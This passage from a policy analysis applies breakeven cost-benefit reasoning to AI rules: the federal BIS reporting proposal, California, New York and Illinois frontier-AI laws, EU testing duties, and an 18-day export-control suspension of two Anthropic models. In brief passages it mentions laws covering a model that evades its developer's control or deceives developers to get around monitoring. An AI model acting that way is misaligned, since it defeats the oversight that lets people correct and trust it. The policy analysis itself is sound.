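| Estimate | Hours per company | Total cost | 1 billion dollar loss | 100 billion dollar loss | 13 trillion dollar loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 280 | $630,000 | 0.063% | 1 in 159,000 | 1 in 21 million |
| BIS | 333 | $750,000 | 0.075% | 1 in 133,000 | 1 in 17 million |
| Grok | 380 | $855,000 | 0.086% | 1 in 117,000 | 1 in 15 million |
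| Claude | 1,140 | $2.57 million | 0.26% | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 5 million |

Rinehart concludes that the chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs than the official sources. This fits most of their answers about two California privacy rules, which he also tested, but not their answers about the BIS rule. For that rule, one answer was below the official figure, one was 14% above it, and only Claude's was much higher.

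The method is weak evidence for any of these numbers. The chatbots had no records of what such reports had cost real companies, and their answers to the same question differed by a factor of four. Rinehart is encouraged by a study that used language models to simulate 1,052 people, but those researchers had interviewed the real people and could check the simulated answers against theirs, while Rinehart had no real answers to check against. He acknowledges this weakness, calling all of the estimates "heroic" and offering the chatbots' answers as a gut check.

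His doubts about official estimates have better support. He cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, examined 200 estimates of paperwork burden. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Errors that large in both directions are a reason to distrust the 5,000-hour estimate, but they don't show that the true figure is higher.

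Rinehart also quotes a technology executive, Peko Wan, who put the annual cost to companies at between $570,000 and $815,500. Dividing those figures by the official 5,000 hours gives exactly $114 and $163.10 an hour, so her range appears to be the official hours multiplied by two wage rates. If so, it supports the $150 an hour assumed here but is not evidence of whether the official hours are too low.

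The hours per company also depend on how many companies must report. If only five met the thresholds, the official total would come to 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's answer. In January 2024 BIS had already sent a mandatory survey on the same subjects to companies developing these models, and it could have gotten a better estimate by asking them how long their answers took.

The dispute over hours hardly matters for the breakeven analysis. Even at ten times the official figure, the rule would cost $7.5 million a year, and to break even it would need to cut the probability of a $100 billion loss by only 1 in 13,000.

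### From a report to a prevented catastrophe

A low threshold is not enough to show that the rule is worthwhile, because a report does not stop a catastrophe by itself. For the rule to prevent one, a report has to reveal the danger in time, and officials have to notice it, have the power to act, and take action that works.

The proposal had several gaps at the start of this chain. It asked companies for the results of tests they had run but did not require them to run any. Having to hand over bad results also gives a company some reason to test less. Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* objects that a model below the computing threshold may also be dangerous, and argues for thresholds based on performance. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warned that quarterly notices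 might miss sudden breakthroughs and recommended that BIS also request reports between deadlines. If a company discovered a danger just after a deadline, BIS might not get the details for four months or more.

Officials also have to learn something from a report that they would not have learned otherwise. By 2026 they had other sources, including voluntary testing before release and, in California, legally required reports to the state about serious incidents.

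Whether officials notice a danger depends on who reads the reports. Judging red-team results on biological weapons takes different expertise from judging the security of a data center, and BIS, an export-control bureau, may not have enough of either. IAPS suggested that BIS pass important findings to other bodies, and perhaps act as a clearing house for them. Wider sharing makes it more likely that someone will spot a danger, but it also gives more people a chance to leak the findings.

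The proposed rule gave BIS no power to halt a training run or block a release, so officials would have needed another law to do either. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024) described the reports as advance notice of activities that the government might want to restrict with export controls. In June 2026 the department did use export controls, ordering Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer.

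According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company called the problem narrow. The department ended the order on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

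So officials can act quickly, and in this case they did so without a reporting rule, but their legal power is less certain. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad prompts its model and gets a reply. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would give officials more direct power by letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm," according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

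Even a lawful order may come too late or fail to address the danger. Export controls cannot recover stolen weights, and they do little about an accident inside a US company whose staff are all American.

Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps gives the rule's effectiveness, as long as each is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones have. The table uses three sets of made-up values and the official cost of $750,000. The last three rows show the baseline probability per year at which the rule breaks even.

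| | Favorable | Middling | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report reveals the danger in time | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Officials notice | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| They have the power to act | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Their action works | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| **Effectiveness** | **16%** | **2.5%** | **0.03%** |
| Baseline needed, 1 billion dollar loss | 0.47% | 3% | cannot break even |
| Baseline needed, 100 billion dollar loss | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 40 |
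| Baseline needed, 13 trillion dollar loss | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 433,000 | 1 in 5,200 |

In the middling case, each step seems reasonably likely, yet the rule stops only one catastrophe in forty. Moving from the favorable column to the poor one raises the required baseline more than 500-fold, while replacing the official hours with Claude's raises it less than fourfold. An agency defending a reporting rule would therefore do better to focus on the steps than on the hours. If any step has a probability of zero, for example because officials have no power to act, the rule prevents nothing through this route, however large the potential loss.

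Reports can also reduce risk even if officials don't act on them. A company that has to describe its security every quarter may fix an embarrassing weakness before the next report is due. This effect is probably smaller when the reports are confidential, since only BIS would see the weakness. Reports could also have option value, by helping officials decide later whether stricter rules are worthwhile.

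### Costs that the hours leave out

The 5,000 hours cover only the time companies spend on the reports. BIS staff also have to write the questions and study the answers. Ten specialists at $250,000 a year each would cost $2.5 million, more than three times what the companies spend. BIS could save that money by not hiring them, but its officials would then be much less likely to notice a danger.

A leak could cost far more. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Its files would describe how the leading developers protect their weights, where they keep their largest clusters and which dangerous abilities their testers have found. The Defense Production Act generally bars officials from disclosing such information, but it wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. If there is a 1% chance each year of a leak that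 costs companies $1 billion, the expected cost is $10 million a year.

A leak could also make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by helping a thief steal a model. Suppose the baseline probability of a $100 billion loss is 1% a year and the rule removes 2.5% of that risk, as in the middling case. The annual probability then falls by 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000. If collecting the secrets raised it by the same amount, that would cancel the reduction.

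Officials may also act on a false alarm. The June 2026 order shows how much disruption a single letter can cause, whether or not the concern behind it was sound. If the reports led to one unfounded suspension every ten years, and each suspension cost users and the developer a combined $200 million, that would add $20 million a year to the proposal's cost.

With all three additions, the rule costs about $33 million a year, 44 times the cost of the paperwork alone. The required risk reductions become 3.3 percentage points, 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 390,000. At the middling effectiveness of 2.5%, the rule can no longer break even on billion-dollar losses, and for a $100 billion loss it needs a baseline risk of 1.3% a year. The added figures are guesses, and a careful agency could probably reduce them. But they are at least as plausible as zero, and with them included, people could reasonably oppose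 a rule that otherwise looks almost free.

The reporting duty would burden some people outside the large companies. The Center for Data Innovation pointed out that open-source projects often have no clear owner who could report possession of the weights, and that the duty might discourage volunteers from contributing. Few volunteer projects would have met the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2024. More might meet it as computing gets cheaper, unless BIS raises the threshold as it expected to.

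### White House review

BIS classed the proposal as a significant regulatory action, so the White House's OIRA had to review it. Its cost of $750,000 a year is far below the $100 million threshold for a full regulatory impact analysis. OIRA has also seldom stopped rules over missing numbers. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn examined 167 of the most economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 quantified at least some costs and some benefits. Susan Dudley, who once ran OIRA, found that agencies withdrew about 6% of the rules they submitted, for various reasons, and that OIRA sent back fewer than 1%.

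Those figures predate the deregulation orders of 2025. Executive Order 14192 now requires both cost savings and ten repeals for each new rule. BIS could easily find the savings for a rule this cheap, but the ten repeals would take as much work as they would for a rule costing a thousand times more.

BIS would have a better claim than most agencies to the order's national security exemption, because it built the whole proposal around national defense. But the 2024 notice lacks the benefit-cost analysis that OIRA requires for the exemption. A breakeven calculation with a serious account of the four steps could supply part of that analysis, though OIRA might not accept it.

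The president's preferences probably matter more than any of this. OIRA's staff serve the president and rarely block a rule he wants or save one he doesn't. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump rejects "overly burdensome regulation" of AI. A reporting duty would not conflict with the order's language on licensing, because it is not a license. But a new proposal would be more likely to fail for lack of a sponsor than because of its arithmetic.

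### The courts

A company that sued over a final rule could argue that BIS lacked the authority to issue it. Until June 2024, a doctrine called Chevron deference required judges to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a little over two months before BIS published the proposal, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

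The text of the Defense Production Act gives BIS considerable support. It allows the president to require reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act, and it expressly covers studies of the industrial base. A challenger could argue that Congress meant surveys of military suppliers, not permanent safety monitoring of commercial software. Breakeven analysis has no bearing on this question, because a rule's benefits can exceed its costs even if Congress never authorized it.

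The company could also argue that the rule was arbitrary and capricious, but the case law favors the agency. In *Investment Company Institute v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2013), a federal appeals court considered another rule that collected data to help prevent a rare disaster, in that case a financial crisis. The challengers objected that the regulator had not quantified the benefit. The court answered that the law does not require agencies to "measure the immeasurable."

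Cass Sunstein, a law professor and former head of OIRA, has applied the same reasoning to an imaginary rule that costs $600 million and lowers the risk of a financial crisis by an unknown amount. He thinks the agency would be wise to do a breakeven analysis, but that a court should not require one. Based on the official estimate of the hours it would require, the BIS rule would cost 1/800 as much as his example.

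The end of Chevron deference did not change the test for arbitrary decisions, but it may encourage judges to trust agencies less in general. In a typical administration, agencies lose about 30% of challenges to their rules, and by one count the first Trump administration had lost nearly 90% by July 2019. Most of these cases are decided on procedure or legal authority, not on the details of a cost-benefit analysis.

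If a judge did look closely at the analysis, the 5,000-hour estimate would be an obvious point to challenge. BIS did not explain where the number came from, and three trade associations told it the number was too low. BIS could answer that complaint, without having to prove its estimate right, by showing that the rule would still break even at ten times the hours. It would also have to explain why it chose a computing threshold over one based on performance, and what officials would do with a report of a dangerous model.

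## Safety plans, incident reports and audits: California, New York and Illinois

While the federal reporting proposal stalled, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that require more than it would have. The largest AI developers must publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, follow those plans, and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois will also require an independent audit every year. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws are similar enough to set a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models in every state.

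### What each law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

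A large developer must publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan has to explain which abilities would make a model dangerous, what the company would do about them, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the plan every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

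New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's requirements. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) is slightly stricter about the safety plan, which must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas a plan in California must describe how the developer "approaches" it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write further rules.

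The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same core requirements and adds an audit. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety plan and disclosure requirements, including the duty to follow its own plan. The developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the findings, and has 30 days after the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

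| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; plans and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

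California and New York legally require large developers to follow their own safety plans. The source for the Illinois penalties is Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

### The smallest catastrophe the laws cover

All three laws define catastrophic risk in nearly identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

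- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A breakeven analysis can use the minimum loss in this definition, which a legislature has already chosen, so the analyst doesn't have to defend her own disaster scenario. A law that costs $25 million a year would have to reduce the annual risk of $1 billion in property damage by 2.5 percentage points to break even.

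The minimum loss is lower when the harm is to people. At $10 million a life, 51 deaths are a loss of $510 million, and the same law would need a reduction of 4.9 percentage points to break even. Serious injuries also count, and regulators value them at less than a death. If one injury counts as a tenth of a death, 51 injuries are a loss of $51 million, and the required reduction is 49 percentage points. The $1 billion benchmark is therefore a minimum only for property damage.

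Most catastrophes would exceed the minimum, and the average loss could be far larger. Losses from disasters often follow something close to a power law, in which:

chance that the loss exceeds x = (minimum / x)^α

average loss = minimum × α / (α − 1)

Very large losses are more common when α is smaller. With a minimum of $1 billion, the average loss is $2 billion if α is 2, $3 billion if it is 1.5, and $11 billion if it is 1.1. To break even, the $25 million law would have to lower the annual probability by 1.25, 0.83 or 0.23 percentage points, respectively. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless the analyst caps the loss. The legal threshold sets the minimum loss, but the average remains unknown because nobody has enough data on AI catastrophes to estimate α.

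Other parts of the definition limit what the analyst can count. These laws don't treat a fall in share prices as property damage, so an incident that destroys $200 million of equipment and cuts stock market value by $5 billion falls outside the definition. The definition also covers harm to which a model only contributed, some of which might have happened without it. If a model's advice raises an attack's chance of success from 20% to 50%, removing the advice avoids only 60% of the expected loss.

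### Incident reports mostly follow the harm

The laws require reports of "critical safety incidents," but most types of incident on the list count only after someone has been hurt. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm to address opponents' concerns.

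One important exception is that developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such a report could give officials a warning before anyone is hurt.

A report that arrives after a disaster can only help prevent the next one. Suppose a $1 billion accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, a similar accident follows 10% of the time, and a report would prevent half of these repeats. Reporting would then prevent one accident every 2,000 years on average, which is worth $500,000 a year. That would pay for at most two officials at $250,000 each. The benefit would be larger if the deception reports revealed dangers early.

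### What compliance might cost

The Illinois audits do not yet have a market price, because the first are not due until 2028. State budgets will eventually show a small part of the total cost. The California committee marked SB 53 as having fiscal effects, but fiscal estimates normally cover only the state's own spending. In New York, the new office will divide its operating expenses among the large developers. If it employed 20 people at $250,000 each, it would cost $5 million a year. An analyst should count that money only once, as either the state's expense or the developers'. Penalties don't belong in the total, since they only move money from a company to the state.

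The best available way to estimate the cost of the audit itself is to add up plausible hours. A team of roughly five people working for a year, or 10,000 hours in total, would cost $4 million at $400 an hour. Help from the developer's own staff might add $1 million, bringing the cost of the audit to $5 million. Five large developers would together spend $25 million a year. These figures are assumptions, and the real cost could be several times higher or lower.

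Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives a much larger figure: Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for evaluating AI from inside the companies that build it. The $1 billion is not the amount Anthropic will pay Accenture. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but the article doesn't give a price.

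Anthropic's share is at least $200 million a year. The table shows the required risk reduction at that cost and at the assumed audit prices.

| Annual cost | 1 billion dollar loss | 100 billion dollar loss | 13 trillion dollar loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million (one audit) | 0.5% | 0.005% | 1 in 2.6 million |
| $25 million (five audits) | 2.5% | 0.025% | 1 in 520,000 |
| $200 million (Anthropic's expected investment) | 20% | 0.2% | 1 in 65,000 |
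| $400 million (both companies' investments) | 40% | 0.4% | 1 in 32,500 |

The $200 million is a poor guide to what an audit required by law would cost. Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's models to find flaws, test their safeguards, and follow decisions while the models are still in training, with access comparable to an employee's. An Illinois auditor mainly has to check whether a company did what the law and its own plan require. Some of the money will probably also benefit other developers, since ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will work with them in similar roles. Anthropic also chose to spend the money, so it counts as a cost of the Illinois law only if the company would have stopped spending it without the law.

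Serious evaluation can also cost less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is little more than a third of what Anthropic expects to invest in one year, and it will fund many kinds of work, including risk assessments and incident investigations.

Requiring auditors to be independent may raise the price of audits. Illinois bars a company from auditing a developer if either has a financial interest in the other, although the developer can pay for the audit. Anthropic and Accenture had already agreed to invest together in a center for designing products around Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether this joint investment would disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic. More than 100 AI researchers have asked for a stricter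 standard, under which evaluators would have no other significant business with frontier AI companies. That would exclude many large consulting firms, and the remaining auditors could probably charge more.

### When developers already do what the law requires

The California and New York legislatures both stated in their laws that the major developers already publish safety plans voluntarily, but justified a mandate by saying that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. A company that already has a plan can comply cheaply, but the law also changes its behavior less.

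Suppose that writing and following safety plans costs developers $20 million a year and removes 2% of the risk. If the baseline probability of a $100 billion loss is 1% a year, that reduction is worth $20 million a year, so the plans break even. Now suppose developers would do 90% of this work anyway. The law then adds only $2 million in costs and $2 million in benefits, so it still breaks even.

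Voluntary practice therefore makes no difference to the result if it lowers the added cost and the added benefit in the same proportion, but often it won't. The law also brings new costs, such as lawyers and state filings, and $1 million of these would raise its cost to $3 million for $2 million of benefit. Developers may also have adopted the most useful precautions first, leaving the law to require only the least useful ones. But if one careless developer accounts for most of the risk and is also the only one without a plan, the law could greatly reduce the risk at little cost.

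The same reasoning applies to each additional state. A developer can reuse most of its California plan in New York and Illinois, so the analysis for New York should count the benefit of faster incident reports and of the new office, and the analysis for Illinois should count mainly the benefit of the audit.

### Making it harder to withdraw quietly

A baseline also includes a forecast of what developers would do without the law. Developers that follow voluntary safety plans today might drop them when competition gets harder, and a law could be worth having mainly because it makes dropping them more difficult.

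In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

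SB 53 was already in force, and it allows this kind of change. A developer can weaken its safety plan at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could act under the weaker plan for several weeks before telling anyone. The deadline applied to Anthropic's pledge only if the pledge was part of the plan that the company published under SB 53, since a developer can keep other safety policies outside that plan. The change quickly became public either way, and the law would matter more for a company that preferred not to disclose one.

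The value of preventing quiet withdrawals depends on how likely they are and how much they would reduce safety. The safety plans in the earlier example are worth $20 million a year. If there is a 10% chance each year that developers would quietly abandon them, and the law prevents half of these withdrawals, it preserves $1 million a year in benefits. If each withdrawal would have lasted five years, the figure is $5 million. That covers the cost of the filings but is well below the $25 million assumed for audits.

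Publicity probably matters more than the penalty. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. A company could choose to pay that rather than delay a profitable model to follow its safety plan. It could more easily promise less in the plan. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that SB 53 does not prescribe any particular standards for what developers disclose. A developer that fears penalties for breaking firm commitments may replace them with vague ones, and the law could then reduce safety.

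### What an audit adds

A published plan does little good if nobody can tell whether the company follows it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law firm Akerman finds that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify compliance, and that the Illinois audit is meant to provide one.

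The audits can only reduce the part of the risk that comes from companies breaking their own plans or the law's other requirements. If this is 10% of the total risk, auditors find 40% of the breaches, and companies correct half of those in time, the audits reduce the total risk by 2%. If they cost $25 million a year, they can't break even on billion-dollar losses. They break even on a $100 billion loss if its baseline probability is at least 1.25% a year, and on a $13 trillion loss if its baseline probability is at least 1 in 10,400 a year.

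Auditors might do better than this if expecting an audit made companies more careful. They would do worse if most of the danger lay in the plans themselves, because a company could follow a bad plan perfectly and receive a clean report. An annual audit may also come too late, since a developer can release several models between audits.

The breakeven point for Illinois also depends on whose losses the state counts. Illinois has about 12.7 million of the country's 340 million people. If a $100 billion loss fell evenly across the country, people in Illinois would bear about $3.7 billion of it. Counting only their losses, audits that cost $25 million would have to reduce the probability of such a loss by 0.67 percentage points to break even, about 27 times the national figure. But a legislature that ignores benefits outside the state should also ignore costs outside it, and most of the audits'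 cost would fall on companies based elsewhere.

### The dispute over the burden

SB 53's supporters included AI safety groups, labor organizations and Anthropic. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee that recorded these positions in September 2025 warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes to the bill.

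Those changes give a good idea of which burdens the opponents cared about. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also let developers keep their assessments of internal models confidential. Each change made the law cheaper for companies or less threatening to them, and probably less effective. The committee's summary lists the concessions without estimating either effect.

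New York's law went through a similar process. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments brought the law into line with California's. They also replaced thresholds based on computing costs with the $500 million revenue test, according to The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

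The revenue test protects smaller developers from most of the cost. In California, a company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million does not have to publish a safety plan. When it releases a model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It still has to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. A company that has never trained a model above the computing threshold has none of these duties.

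The burden rises sharply once a company passes the threshold. In Illinois, a $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.01% for one with $50 billion. This fixed cost can protect the largest companies from competition. It would also give a growing developer a reason to stay just below the threshold, although few companies would turn down much revenue to avoid a $5 million bill.

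The exemption also means that a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model as dangerous as any other without having to publish a plan for managing it. If such companies accounted for 10% of the total risk, even perfect safety plans at the large developers could remove at most 90% of it. California's legislators recognized that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the law's definitions.

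## Testing before release and the cost of delay

California, New York and Illinois let each developer decide in its own safety plan how to test a model, while the European Union's AI Act requires testing by law. Published estimates put the cost of the tests at a few million dollars per model at most, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of a large catastrophe would justify them. But if testing delays a release, the delay can cost hundreds of times as much as the tests, and an estimate of compliance hours doesn't include that cost.

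### What the EU requires

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk." A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, lists the duties as model evaluation, adversarial testing (also called red-teaming), risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

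These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

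A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the EU duties delay a release only if the tests take longer than the rest of the launch preparations or reveal a problem the developer has to fix.

### The 2021 cost estimates are for other duties

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) doesn't help estimate the cost of these duties, because the duties for models with systemic risk were added later, during the negotiations over the Act. It compared a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, and mandatory requirements for either high-risk applications or all AI applications. It put the cost of meeting the main requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per application, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Those figures are for products such as software that screens job applicants, not for frontier models.

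The best-known dispute over the Act's cost also concerned high-risk systems. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, estimated for the Center for Data Innovation that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS, the think tank that had led the cost study behind the Commission's assessment, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that he had misused its numbers, probably by applying its estimate of a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI. CEPS expected only about 10% of AI systems to be high-risk, and the full 17% applied only to companies that did none of the required work already. If only 10% of spending is counted, the same calculation gives about €3 billion over five years, before any reduction for work that companies already do.

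The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the cost of quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to check its products. Mueller included the cost of setting one up, which CEPS put at €193,000 to €330,000. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) recounts that Commission staff told reporters this was "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one. Mueller answered that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk.

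CEPS made the stronger case about the €31 billion, because the proposal never applied its main requirements to all AI. CEPS's own 10% figure could still be wrong, and CEPS acknowledged that others could reasonably challenge it. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a later and much higher estimate of €3.3 billion a year from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE. The CEPS assumptions imply about that much over five years. None of these totals separates out the cost of testing a frontier model.

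### What it costs to evaluate a frontier model

In its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), The Future Society, a nonprofit that was arguing for stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft of the Act. It considered this draft the most demanding version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, it estimated €644,042 for internal evaluations, €410,201 for external ones, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the roughly €2 billion it would cost to build the model.

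The percentage understates the burden because the €2 billion includes the full price of chips that the developer can reuse for later models. The €1.4 million may also be too low. The internal figure covers five people's salaries for a little over five months but excludes computing, and testing a model on long, realistic tasks can require a lot of computing. The Future Society estimated the cost of external evaluations by consulting experts and using costs from other regulated industries, because the academics and nonprofits then doing this work did not charge market prices.

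The amount of labor is at least plausible. Five people would work about 4,500 hours in that time. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own teams, two governments and several outside organizations had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch.

The tests and paperwork cost about $1.6 million per model, at an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. To break even, they must lower the probability that the model causes a $1 billion loss by 0.16 percentage points, or 1 in 625. The required reduction is 1 in 62,500 for a $100 billion loss and about 1 in 8 million for a $13 trillion loss. If the true cost were ten times as high, the tests would need to lower the probability of a $100 billion loss by only 1 in 6,250.

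### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 gives some idea of the cost of keeping a frontier model from its users, although it was not a testing rule. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 only three days earlier, so the suspension was more like a late release than the loss of an established product. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

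The order took effect as soon as it arrived on June 12. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, not just foreign nationals, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. On June 26 the department allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 became available again on July 1, the day after the order ended, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

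The department cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Using these provisions to restrict every foreign person was unprecedented. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export.

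An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The order ended a week later. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, attribute its end to informal negotiations.

In May 2026 Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $47 billion a year, or about $2.3 billion over eighteen days. That is more than 1,400 times the estimated cost of the tests. If society had lost the whole amount, the suspension would have cost more than preventing a $1 billion catastrophe would have saved. To break even, it would have needed a one-off reduction of 2.3 percentage points in the probability of a $100 billion loss, or of about 1 in 5,600 in the probability of a $13 trillion loss.

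### Why revenue is a poor measure

Anthropic lost less than $2.3 billion, because the order covered only two models and customers could still use all the others, including Claude Opus 4.8. Some customers may have postponed work until July. Anthropic also saved the cost of running the two models for 18 days, so its loss was smaller than its lost sales.

Society's loss differs from Anthropic's because, if a customer switched to OpenAI, Anthropic's lost sale was OpenAI's gain. The loss to society was the trouble of switching, plus any value the customer lost by using a less suitable model. Suspending every frontier model at once would cost society far more per model, because customers would have no similar model to switch to.

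But revenue also leaves out much of what users lose. Someone who pays $20 a month for a tool may value it at $100, and a free user adds nothing to subscription revenue, however useful the tool is. The organizations that had been using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks. If attackers had other tools during that time, the suspension could have made a serious cyberattack more likely, which would offset part of any reduction in risk from the order.

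### Measuring what users lose

**Consumer surplus** is the value that users get beyond what they pay. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimate that generative AI produced $97 billion of consumer surplus in the United States in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue, according to an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). In a set of slides, Collis multiplies 82.3 million users by $98 a month for 12 months to get the $97 billion.

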